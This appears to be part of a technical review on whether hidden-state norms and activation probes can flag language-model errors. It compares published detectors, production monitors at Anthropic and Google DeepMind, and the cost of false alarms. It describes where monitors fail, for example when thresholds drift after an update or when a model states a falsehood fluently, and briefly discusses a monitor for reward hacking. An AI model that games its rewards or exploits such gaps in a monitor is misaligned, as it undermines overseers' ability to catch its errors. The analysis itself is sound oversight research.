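The norm's correlation with the loss, controlling only for output confidence ($b$), would settle whether the norm predicts errors that output probabilities miss. Carmichael does not report $b$ in the main text or the appendices, which give only the probe's correlation under each set of controls. Calculating it would not require a new experiment, because the study recorded the loss, the confidence and the norm for every token.

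The regression used to make the training labels includes a coefficient for the norm. According to the paper, this coefficient hardly changed when Carmichael fitted the regression to different documents in four models. The paper doesn't give its value, but the released result files do. The coefficient's sign would show whether long or short vectors go with unexpectedly high losses, and its size, multiplied by the norm's standard deviation, would give a rough idea of how much the norm adds.

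The norm may be relevant in some models. In Pythia 410M, controlling for the norm alone raised the correlation between the probe's output and the loss from 0.175 to 0.212, which can only happen if the norm is correlated with at least one of them.

A convincing test would also control for predictive entropy, since doing so removed much of the probe's signal. It would have to compare each norm with the usual norm for that token and position. Without that comparison, a positive result could just mean that rare words have unusual norms and are hard to predict.

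### Models in which the signal disappears

A probe that works in one model may detect almost nothing in another. Carmichael ran the same procedure on the Pythia models, which share their training text, tokenizer and type of optimiser but differ in size and shape. One extra run used a deduplicated version of the text. The last column includes the control based on the final layer's hidden state.

| Pythia model | Layers | Attention heads | Correlation given confidence and norm | With the final-layer control |
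|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, no duplicates | 24 | 16 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

In all three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads, the correlation fell to about 0.10, below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the limit of detection. No layer did much better, and nonlinear probes raised the correlation only slightly. Model size does not explain the drop, since the 1B model has a clear signal while a smaller and a larger model do not.

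The correlation also fell in larger Llama models, from 0.286 at 1 billion parameters to 0.091 at 3 billion and 0.093 at 8 billion, but in Qwen 2.5 it stayed between 0.21 and 0.28 from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

Carmichael's title attributes the difference to architecture, which is too strong a claim. Mistral 7B has the same number of layers, heads and hidden entries as Llama 3.1 8B, yet its correlation was 0.313. Within Pythia, the only models with 24 layers are also the only ones with 16 heads, so comparing them with the other models can't separate the effect of layer count from that of head count. The correlation also changed during training. In Pythia 1.4B, it was 0.314 after 1,000 steps, 0.113 after 32,000, 0.214 after 64,000 and 0.106 at the end. A team that tested the model after 64,000 steps would have judged it suitable for monitoring, but the finished model was not. Its next-token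 predictions improved between those two points, so ordinary quality measures would not have revealed that the signal had weakened.

A low correlation can also come from a poorly trained probe. In the smallest Qwen model, the correlation stayed near 0.15 until the probe was trained on about 540,000 tokens, which raised it to 0.215. The type of training text also matters. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe trained on Wikipedia scored 0.191 on general web text, while one trained on web text scored −0.029.

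All of these figures control for the norm, so they don't show whether the norm itself predicts the loss, even in the models where the probe fails.

### One error in eight

Wrong answers matter more for oversight than surprising tokens. Carmichael therefore applied the Wikipedia-trained probes, without further training, to answers from three instruction-tuned models. The questions came from SQuAD (reading comprehension), MedQA (medical exams) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). One monitor flagged the 20% of answers with the highest average probe score, and the other flagged the 20% with the lowest average confidence.

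In seven of the nine combinations of model and test, the probe alone caught 10.9 to 13.4 percent of the errors. In the other two, both with Phi-3 Mini, the share was 6.6 percent on SQuAD and 4.1 percent on MedQA.

Carmichael summarises this as catching about one in eight of the confident errors that confidence monitoring misses. But the reported percentages are shares of all errors, not just the missed ones. Random flagging at this rate would catch about a fifth of the missed errors, so catching one in eight would be worse than chance.

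As a share of all errors, the result is harder to judge. If confidence catches a share $c$ of the errors and a random monitor flags a share $f$ of the answers, the random monitor alone catches

$$f\,(1-c).$$

For next-token prediction in GPT-2, where an error means a loss above the median, the probe caught 14.9 percent at a flag rate of 20 percent. Carmichael calculates that a random monitor would catch 13.0 percent, only 1.9 points less. The 13.0 percent figure implies that confidence caught 35 percent. At a flag rate of 10 percent, the probe caught 10.8 percent and a random monitor would catch 8.1 percent.

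Carmichael gives no random baseline for the question-answering tests and acknowledges that their results do not establish an advantage over chance. By the formula, the best of the nine results, 13.4 percent, beats a random monitor only if confidence caught more than 33 percent of the errors. That threshold rises to 45 percent for a result of 10.9 percent and to nearly 80 percent for Phi-3 Mini's result of 4.1 percent.

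A monitor can get exclusive catches just by flagging different outputs than confidence does, even if its signal is uninformative. In the next-token results, at a flag rate of 20 percent, exclusive catches were 12.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, where the probe found almost no signal, and 13.0 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the signal was clear. On the question-answering tests, confidence was the more precise of the two monitors at every flag rate. A fairer comparison would give confidence alone the same total number of flags as the two monitors combined.

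Fluent falsehoods, which a model states with high confidence, are the hardest errors for a confidence monitor to catch. On that subset of TruthfulQA, the probe's AUROCs in the three models were 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probe was therefore weakest on the errors where another signal would be most useful.

### Adding hidden states to a strong baseline

An incremental test on finished answers avoids these problems with exclusive catches. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built the best error predictor they could without hidden states. It combined five kinds of information: the answer itself, its length and format, its text, the token probabilities together with agreement between repeated samples, and the prompt. They then added the score of a classifier trained on hidden states from about 70 percent of the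 way through the network.

The study used two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to give the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that did not exist. In the other, the model answered multiple-choice questions. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task and model | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
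|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue numbers, Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Catalogue numbers, Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |
| Multiple choice, Llama, full response in the baseline | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

Adding hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.004 for catalogue numbers and 0.039 for multiple choice. On their own, hidden states scored highest on catalogue numbers, with an AUROC of 0.94, even though they added the least there. Reporting only the 0.94 would have been very misleading about their value to a monitor.

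The first task was unusually easy for the baseline. In Qwen, the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. The same numbers could appear in both the training and test data, so the classifier may have learned which ones were fake. Li and colleagues say their data do not show how well the method would work on new numbers. The task also counted real but incorrect catalogue numbers as correct answers, so it tested for fabrication and would have missed many ordinary mistakes.

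The multiple-choice gains are larger, but they depend on the quality of the baseline. Llama usually explained its answer. When the researchers gave the baseline that explanation as well as the chosen option, the gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. When they removed both the token probabilities and the repeated samples, the gain from hidden states grew, but the combined predictor got worse. A large gain from hidden states can therefore indicate weak output measures.

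None of these results tests the norm on its own. The main classifier was linear, and a linear classifier cannot compute a norm. It scores the zero vector exactly halfway between (3, 4) and (−3, −4), so it can't score both of those longer vectors above the zero vector. Its gains are therefore not a strict upper limit on what the norm could add. But two nonlinear classifiers, which could have detected an effect of length, did no better than the linear one on Qwen's multiple-choice answers. One gained 0.0228 and the other 0.0045, with a confidence interval that included zero.

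### Step lengths between layers

Several error detectors combine the size of hidden states or their updates with direction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average the hidden states over an answer's tokens at each layer and follow this average through the network. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they measure the length of the step and the angle between the two states:

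$$M_\ell = \|h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell\|_2, \qquad A_\ell = \arccos\frac{h_{\ell+1}\cdot h_\ell}{\|h_{\ell+1}\|_2\,\|h_\ell\|_2}.$$

The method divides the step lengths by the straight-line distance from the first state to the last, and the angles by the angle between those two states. In Qwen2-7B, correct answers had longer relative steps and smaller relative angles than wrong ones in all four subject areas tested. The method needs no labelled answers, which makes it one of the most similar to a simple norm monitor.

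One version of the score, CoE-R, subtracts the relative angle from the relative step length and averages over layers. On mathematics problems, its AUROC averaged 0.694 across seven models, compared with 0.661 for output entropy. But in Qwen1.5-7B its AUROC was 0.384, so wrong answers tended to have higher scores. A second version, CoE-C, treats each step as a point in the complex plane, with the step length as its distance from the origin and the angle as its direction. Its AUROC in the same model was 0.772.

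A step length is not a norm, and it does not isolate size. By the law of cosines,

$$M_\ell^2 = \|h_\ell\|_2^2 + \|h_{\ell+1}\|_2^2 - 2\,\|h_\ell\|_2\,\|h_{\ell+1}\|_2\cos A_\ell.$$

Two states of lengths 3 and 4 are 1 apart if they point the same way and 5 apart if they are at right angles, so even a detector that used only $M_\ell$ would partly measure direction.

The pattern has not held up well on other data. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on a wider set of tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average AUROC was 0.542 for CoE-R and 0.613 for CoE-C, compared with 0.676 for plain entropy. On the science questions in SciQ, CoE-R scored 0.654 in that model and 0.323 in Llama-3.1-8B. The second figure is well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so an operator who copied the rule from the smaller model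 would have flagged mainly correct answers in the larger one. The effect of the norm-based response selector in *The Tell-Tale Norm* also varied by task, with better results in mathematics and worse results on factual questions.

### Spread across layers

Srey and colleagues propose a looser assumption, that errors show up in how widely a token's hidden states are spread across the layers. Their detector, SIVR, computes three numbers for each token. Generalised variance measures the volume the states occupy. Circular variance rescales every state to length 1 and measures how much the directions differ. The third number is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. A small trained network takes the whole sequence of these numbers as input, together with a compressed version of the hidden states, and predicts whether the answer is wrong.

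The full detector averaged an AUROC of about 0.80 across models, outperforming the 14 methods it was compared with. The ablations show how much some of its components contribute.

| Inputs to the trained network | Average AUROC, Ministral-8B | Average AUROC, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Both variances | 0.713 | 0.771 |
| Both variances and entropy | 0.763 | 0.777 |
| Hidden states | 0.755 | 0.781 |
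| Everything (SIVR) | 0.781 | 0.795 |

Entropy added 5 points in Ministral and less than 1 in Llama. The table has no row for entropy alone, so it doesn't show how much the variances add to an output measure, which is the question the fourth premise raises. The table also doesn't separate size from direction. A separate chart compares the two variances individually, but generalised variance responds to both size and direction. Srey and colleagues prove that its upper limit depends on how much the norms vary across layers and how far the directions agree.

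When they trained detectors on one kind of question and tested them on another, simple statistics held up better than full hidden states. The AUROC fell by 12 points, to 0.606, with the three numbers alone, and by 22 points, to 0.494, with full hidden states. A detector with few inputs is less able to learn the peculiarities of its training questions. A norm might have the same advantage, although 0.606 is still weak.

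SIVR's reported failures are also relevant to a norm monitor. It sometimes flagged correct answers that contained rare names or technical terms. It missed errors confined to one decisive word in an otherwise fluent answer.

### Ratios and projections

The D-Score goes to the other extreme and discards overall size. Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, place the hidden states of all tokens in a text side by side as a matrix. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how strongly the states extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The D-Score is the number of directions for which

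$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_i} \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a fixed tolerance. With singular values of 100, 40 and 8 and a tolerance of 5, the score is 2. Doubling every hidden state gives 200, 80 and 16, and the score is still 2. Raimondi and colleagues expect false claims to raise the score, because the model may represent both the claim and evidence against it.

In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.63 to 0.67 on one collection of texts with marked errors and 0.57 to 0.62 on another. An earlier score, based on the average magnitude of the spectrum, reached 0.52 to 0.58. The two scores differ in more than their use of shape or size, so this gap may not mean that shape is more useful. The reported results are for the best layer in each model, but a deployed monitor would have to use a layer chosen in advance. The shape-based score also can't exceed the number of tokens,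 so it may partly measure length. Longer texts were more likely to count as wrong, because a single error was enough.

Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that the D-Score can miss errors that mainly change the magnitude of the hidden states. They do not measure how common such errors are.

In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) project the update that each layer adds to the residual stream onto the directions of the tokens in the context. They turn the projections into a probability distribution with softmax and compare it with the layer's attention weights. A small network uses the differences at all layers to predict errors. The size of an update affects the distribution through the softmax. For example, projections of 1 and 0 become 0.73 and 0.27, while an update three times as long in the same direction gives projections of 3 and 0, which become 0.95 and 0.05.

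The full method had an AUROC of 0.844 with Gemma-2 on HaluEval, a collection of questions for detecting false answers. Replacing the attention weights with a uniform distribution reduced it to 0.799. This ablation measures the contribution of attention. Measuring the contribution of the updates' size would require rescaling every update to the same length before projecting it.

### What doubling the states would change

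Doubling every hidden state would leave the output probabilities unchanged, so a simple check on any of these detectors is to work out from its formula how the doubling would change its score.

| Score | How size enters | Effect of doubling every hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| CoE-R | step lengths relative to the total distance | none |
| CoE-C | step lengths | doubles |
| Generalised variance in SIVR | spread across layers | rises |
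| D-Score | only through ratios | none |
| ICR Score | length of each update before softmax | projections become more uneven |

CoE-R and the D-Score don't depend on the overall length of the activations, so their success is no evidence that a norm monitor would catch errors the output misses. The other three depend on both length and direction, so a good result could come from either.

An experiment could separate the effects of length and direction by running a detector twice on the same answers, first with the original hidden states and then with every state rescaled to the average length for its layer. Both runs would include output confidence and entropy. If the AUROC fell after rescaling, the difference would estimate what length adds to direction and the output measures. A third run, using only the norm and the same output measures, would be of more practical use to an operator because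 it would test whether a signal that needs almost no computation helps detect errors that confidence misses.

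## Whether a norm-based flag would help in deployment

The fifth premise is that a norm-based flag would catch the outputs that matter without creating too much extra work. A score can predict errors better than chance and still fail this test, because serious failures are rare and reviewers have limited time. AI developers already run other kinds of activation monitors on live systems, and the results from those monitors indicate how well a norm-based one would have to perform.

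### From a norm to an alert

The operator first has to choose which layer to read and how to pool across tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's monitor for cyberattack requests, which reads one layer from the middle of the network. A norm monitor at that depth would have to leave out the first token and any others with massive activations.

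The choice of pooling method can matter more than the choice of layer. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts with a harmful request within a very large body of code. The table shows three of their probe designs.

| How the probe pools its token scores | Harmful short prompts missed | Harmful long prompts missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
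| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest learned weighted average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first two rows show that the average dilutes outliers and the maximum tends to rise with length. The third design largely avoids both problems, but it learns from labelled examples which tokens to weight, so an untrained norm monitor can use only the average or the maximum.

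The operator then sets the threshold by running the system on reference traffic, a sample of ordinary use, and picking a percentile of the scores. The 99th percentile gives a flag rate of about 1 percent on similar traffic, but a small sample makes this imprecise. Only ten of 1,000 reference outputs lie above the 99th percentile, so the true flag rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 percent. A threshold from another task is not a reliable substitute, since no single cutoff worked across benchmarks.

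Conformal prediction is a more formal way to set the threshold. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for robots, uses it to calculate an upper limit for the score at each moment of a task, based on runs in which the robot succeeded. If new successful runs resemble the old ones, at most a chosen share of them will cross the limit at any point. The method works for any single-number score, including a norm. But it limits only false alarms, so a score unrelated to failure could meet the same guarantee and still miss almost every failure.

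Finally, an alert has to lead to an action. The system can decline to answer or hold the output until a person has checked it. *SAFE* either stops the robot or has a person take over. The system can also pass the output to a slower, more accurate monitor. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds for this. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one count as harmful, and a language model judges the rest. When the language model judged 8 percent of prompts, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either monitor alone, although the error bars were wide.

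### When the threshold stops working

A norm threshold is sensitive to small changes in the model. Guda found that norms varied by only 2 to 4 percent across similar prompts. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 percent of the mean and the monitor flags the top 5 percent of outputs. If an update raised every norm by 3 percent, the flag rate would rise from 5 to about 26 percent, even if the answers were no worse.

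Several routine changes could cause such a shift. Fine-tuning changes the weights. Quantisation, which stores numbers at lower precision to save memory, adds rounding errors to the hidden states, and the operator would have to measure whether these errors change the norm. A new system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation, changes the context of every token. A new model version may have norms on a different scale.

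Trained probes have the same problem, though they tolerate some changes. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained a monitor on two fine-tuned versions of a model and found that it still worked on four others fine-tuned on mixtures of the same data. Moving a probe to a different model is harder. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a probe at Anthropic that reads the activations of the model it protects. They experimented with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, but the production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed one that read Sonnet 4.5's own activations.

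Resetting a norm threshold is easier than retraining a probe because it needs only new unlabelled traffic. Resetting restores the flag rate, but it doesn't show that the flagged outputs are still the ones more likely to be wrong. The relation between a hidden-state score and errors can reverse from one model to the next, as it did for CoE-R on science questions. Checking for a reversal requires examples of real failures, so a norm monitor still needs labelled data, at least for testing.

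A norm-based flag requires access to the model's hidden states. The developer has this access, and so does an organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware. A company that uses a model through the developer's interface usually receives only the text and perhaps some token probabilities. It could build a monitor based on output confidence but would depend on the developer for one based on norms.

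### Forty failures in 2,020 alerts

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are serious failures. A flag that catches 40 percent of the failures and has a 20 percent false positive rate would raise 40 true alerts and 1,980 false ones, so about one alert in 50 would be a real failure. At three minutes per alert, a reviewer would spend 101 hours finding 40 failures, and the other 60 would go unflagged. Flagging the same number of outputs at random would catch about 20 failures.

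Raising the threshold doesn't make up for a weak score. A score that catches 40 percent of failures at a false positive rate of 20 percent has an AUROC of 0.66, if the scores of failures and ordinary outputs follow bell curves of equal width. That is close to the D-Score's best results and somewhat below the average for CoE-R on mathematics problems. The first three rows of the table show what this score would catch at different thresholds.

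| Monitor | False positive rate | Failures caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with AUROC 0.66 | 20% | 40 | 1,980 | 2% |
| Same score | 5% | 15 | 495 | 3% |
| Same score | 1% | 4 | 99 | 4% |
| Trained probe | 1% | 43 | 99 | 30% |

The last row uses the detection rate that McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report for probes that recognise high-stakes conversations. These probes detect high stakes rather than failures, so the row only illustrates what a stronger score could do. Such a score would catch ten times as many failures with the same number of false alarms. The researchers were disappointed even with this rate, because a prompted 70-billion-parameter language model caught about 55 percent, and they therefore recommend such probes as a first filter.

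Whether a flag is worth having depends on how the operator weighs false alarms against misses. To choose their threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted error in which the false positive rate on ordinary requests counts ten times as much as the share of attacks missed:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{50\cdot\text{FPR} + 5\cdot\text{FNR}}{55}.$$

Here FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the share of attacks missed. A monitor that never flags anything has an FPR of 0 and an FNR of 1, which gives a cost of 0.09. The flag with 2,020 alerts has a cost of 0.24, so by this measure the operator would be better off with no monitor. At an FPR of 1 percent, the same score is still slightly worse than no monitor, while the trained probe is better, with a cost of 0.06. These weights suit a monitor that can block users. An operator who only sends outputs for review could reasonably give false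 alarms less weight.

False alarms also accumulate over long tasks. If a monitor checks an agent at each of 100 steps, with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63 percent, assuming the steps are independent. In practice, neighbouring steps are similar, so alarms tend to come in clusters.

In one robot experiment, a monitor with a very high AUROC still raised frequent alarms. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut the robot's success rate from 57 to 17 percent. A linear probe identified the steps just before a failure with an AUROC of 0.972. But when they set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs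 with unaltered images, the monitor raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run in those same runs.

Some of the warnings may have been justified, since the robot also failed 43 of 100 tasks with unaltered images in the main comparison. The AUROC is probably too high as well, because the training and test runs shared tasks and starting positions. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the same probe scored 0.689.

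### Sure, unsure, harmless, harmful

Reviewers mainly want to find harmful outputs, and uncertainty is a poor guide to harm. Either kind of output can be harmful or harmless.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is sure** | It names the capital of France. | Asked to free disk space, an agent deletes a company's only backup. |
| **Model is unsure** | It picks one of many good titles for a poem. | It guesses a child's dose of an unfamiliar medicine. |

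A perfect uncertainty monitor would flag the poem and the medicine but let the backup deletion through. The delete command is standard, so the model may give every token in it a probability close to 1. The request is familiar and the reasoning is easy, so nothing a norm might measure would have an unusual value. The command is a mistake because of its effect on this particular company, which the agent may never have checked.

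Mahato and Ren make the same point about robots, noting that an unusual camera image may be harmless and a familiar one may come just before a failure. *SAFE* rejects the assumption that any unfamiliar task is a failure, because general-purpose robots constantly meet new tasks.

Detecting uncertainty would serve only part of the purpose of oversight. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as things monitoring should detect. An agent can take an unauthorised action confidently, so a norm monitor could at best help with mistakes, and only those the model makes while unsure.

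An operator can measure risk separately from hidden states, for example with a simple rule that requires approval for any command that deletes data or moves money. The operator could then use a norm-based flag to choose which of the risky outputs to review first. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 outputs are high-stakes and contain 80 of the 100 serious failures. Reviewing all 500 would find 80 failures, or about one failure for every six outputs reviewed. If the flag had the same detection and false positive rates within this group, it would raise 116 alerts, of which 32 would be failures, or about one in four.

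Most of the improvement in this example comes from the filter for stakes, which raises the share of failures among the reviewed outputs from 1 to 16 percent. Adding the norm raises it to 28 percent but misses 48 of the 80 failures. That might be a good tradeoff for an operator who can't review all 500 outputs, but not for one who can.

### What working monitors read

Most activation monitors that developers use, or have tested for use, are trained to recognise a specific property. In a 2025 project for the research programme LASR Labs, for example, McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a wrong answer could do real harm. They had GPT-4o write about 8,000 examples of high- and low-stakes conversations and removed those whose stakes were obvious from words such as "emergency". They then trained the probes on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B.

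On real-world data that differed from the training examples, the best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. They performed about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the computation. Adding 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting raised the AUROC to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97. The probes still made crude mistakes, such as giving a high score to a remark about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit.

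Anthropic's production monitor is designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it writes. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a separate language model also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. For a month, the monitor ran on live traffic without acting on its decisions. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges, and the full system would have refused 0.05 percent.

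The probe can raise so many alerts because a second model checks them using little compute. A norm monitor with a flag rate of 5 percent could also serve as a first stage, but it would have to flag most of the failures. The second stage can dismiss false alarms but can't recover a failure that the first stage didn't flag. At about that flag rate, the score with an AUROC of 0.66 would flag only 15 of 100 failures.

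Activation probes can also complement monitors that read text. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a text-reading model's scores than two text-reading models' scores agreed with each other. An earlier paper, *Activation Monitoring*, reports that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated. Both results concern probes trained to detect harmful content, so they do not show that an untrained norm would complement a text monitor.

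OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its own agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines a process with activation probes at layer 0, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. Monitoring still usually relies on reading text. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning.

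Wilhelm and colleagues built a prototype monitor for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing what its developers intended. They passed hidden states through sparse autoencoders and trained a linear classifier to tell a model fine-tuned on reward hacking from one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. The monitor averages the classifier's probability over tokens and layers and raises a flag when the average reaches 0.5.

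For models fine-tuned on mixtures new to the monitor, these flags matched GPT-4o's judgments of the answers with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.95. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases caught, and a perfect score is 1. However, the classifier learned to recognise which fine-tuning a model had received, so it may be better at detecting that a model tends to hack rewards than at detecting the particular answers in which it does.

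### Length and direction in robots and agents

*SAFE* comes closer to testing whether length is useful. It presents a detector that uses the final-layer features of robot models to estimate whether the robot is about to fail, and compares it with simpler scores. Two of these scores measure how far the current features lie from those of earlier successful and failed runs. One uses Euclidean distance, which depends on both length and direction, and the other uses cosine distance, which ignores length. The table shows AUROCs on tasks that the detectors had not been trained on.

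| Robot model and test | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance | *SAFE*, simple network |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.552 | 0.695 | 0.735 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.841 | 0.846 | 0.804 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.707 | 0.703 | 0.733 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.684 | 0.713 | 0.848 |
| Average | 0.696 | 0.739 | 0.780 |

Ignoring length helped on average, but nearly all of the gain came from OpenVLA. In the other three rows, the two distances scored within 0.03 of each other. Length can make a distance less accurate and still be useful as a separate score, as with the Mahalanobis distance in image classifiers. The table doesn't test length on its own.

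Scores based on the probabilities of the robot's action tokens did even worse, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.62 on the new tasks. Norms may therefore be more likely to be useful in robots than in chatbots, where output confidence and entropy work better as uncertainty signals.

A monitor for agents by Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, discards length completely. They wanted to know whether an agent had settled on an approach before finishing its task. Llama-3.1-70B answered each of 100 questions ten times, searching for documents as it went. At the fourth step, the researchers took the hidden state $h_i$ at the last token of each run $i$ and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of the $n$ runs:

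$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|_2\,\|h_j\|_2}.$$

A high value means the runs reached similar states. The number of steps also tended to vary less from run to run on questions with higher values (correlation −0.35). A classifier given three partial runs could predict whether an agent's behaviour on a question would be stable or variable, with an average AUROC of 0.81.

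Stable behaviour did not indicate a correct answer. The average similarity was 0.903 for questions the agent nearly always got right and 0.932 for questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer, and the difference was not statistically significant. Probes trained to predict correctness from the hidden state of a single run had AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.56. An operator who approved stable runs without checking them would have let through many confident mistakes.

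The similarity of the retrieved text predicted variability better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63, and controlling for it removed almost all of the hidden-state correlation. Runs that retrieve the same documents tend to have similar hidden states and to behave alike. The hidden-state correlation was also absent on the harder half of the questions. Tests of a norm monitor would need to control for the text in the same way.

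### The best case for the norm

A linear probe takes as little compute as the norm, though people usually recommend the norm for its low compute. The probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight, instead of squaring it as the norm does, and then adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter model. Computing the norm at every layer would take about as many operations as the probe.

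The norm's main advantage is that it needs no labelled examples and no prior idea of what will go wrong. This matters little for a known danger, because training examples can be generated. McKenzie and colleagues produced theirs with a language model, and a few dozen local examples improved the probe further. But nobody can collect examples of a fault they haven't anticipated. A blank camera image, a damaged file or a software error that scrambles the text could produce unusual norms, and a crude alarm would be better than none. Simple checks on the input would also catch some of these faults, but not an error inside the model's own software.

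The norm could also help monitor the system as a whole. If the standard deviation across outputs is 3 percent, the average over 10,000 independent outputs has a standard error of 0.03 percent. A shift of half a percent in that average would be easy to detect, though it would be far too small to notice in a single output. It might mean that an update had changed the model or that users had started asking about something new. An engineer alerted to the shift could check whether the other monitors needed recalibrating. One alarm a week would be tolerable even if most were harmless.

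This use avoids the base-rate problem because it doesn't try to identify individual failures, but it needs its own evidence. An operator could introduce known faults into a test system, such as a wrong system prompt or a corrupted layer, and measure how often the average norm reveals them and how often it shifts for unimportant reasons. The test should also track average output entropy and average answer length, which might reveal the same faults without access to hidden states.

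The case for flagging individual outputs needs stronger evidence, since even a trained probe that alone caught about one error in eight did not clearly beat random flagging. To gather that evidence, an operator could correct each norm for token and layer, then run a norm monitor silently on live traffic, as Anthropic did with its probe. Reviewers would examine the 1 percent of outputs with the most unusual norms, the 2 percent with the lowest output confidence, and a random sample of the rest, without knowing why each output was chosen. They would judge whether each answer was wrong and how serious each failure was.

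Reviewing the second percent by confidence gives the existing signal the same extra review time as the norm. The trial would have to be large. If one in 100 outputs had a serious failure, 1,000 reviews would find about 10 failures with a flag no better than chance, and about 20 with a flag twice as good. Chance can move such counts by several failures in either direction, so the operator would need several thousand reviews per group to detect a smaller advantage. If reviewing outputs flagged by the norm found no more serious failures than reviewing the second percent by confidence, the operator should flag more outputs by confidence and leave the norm out.
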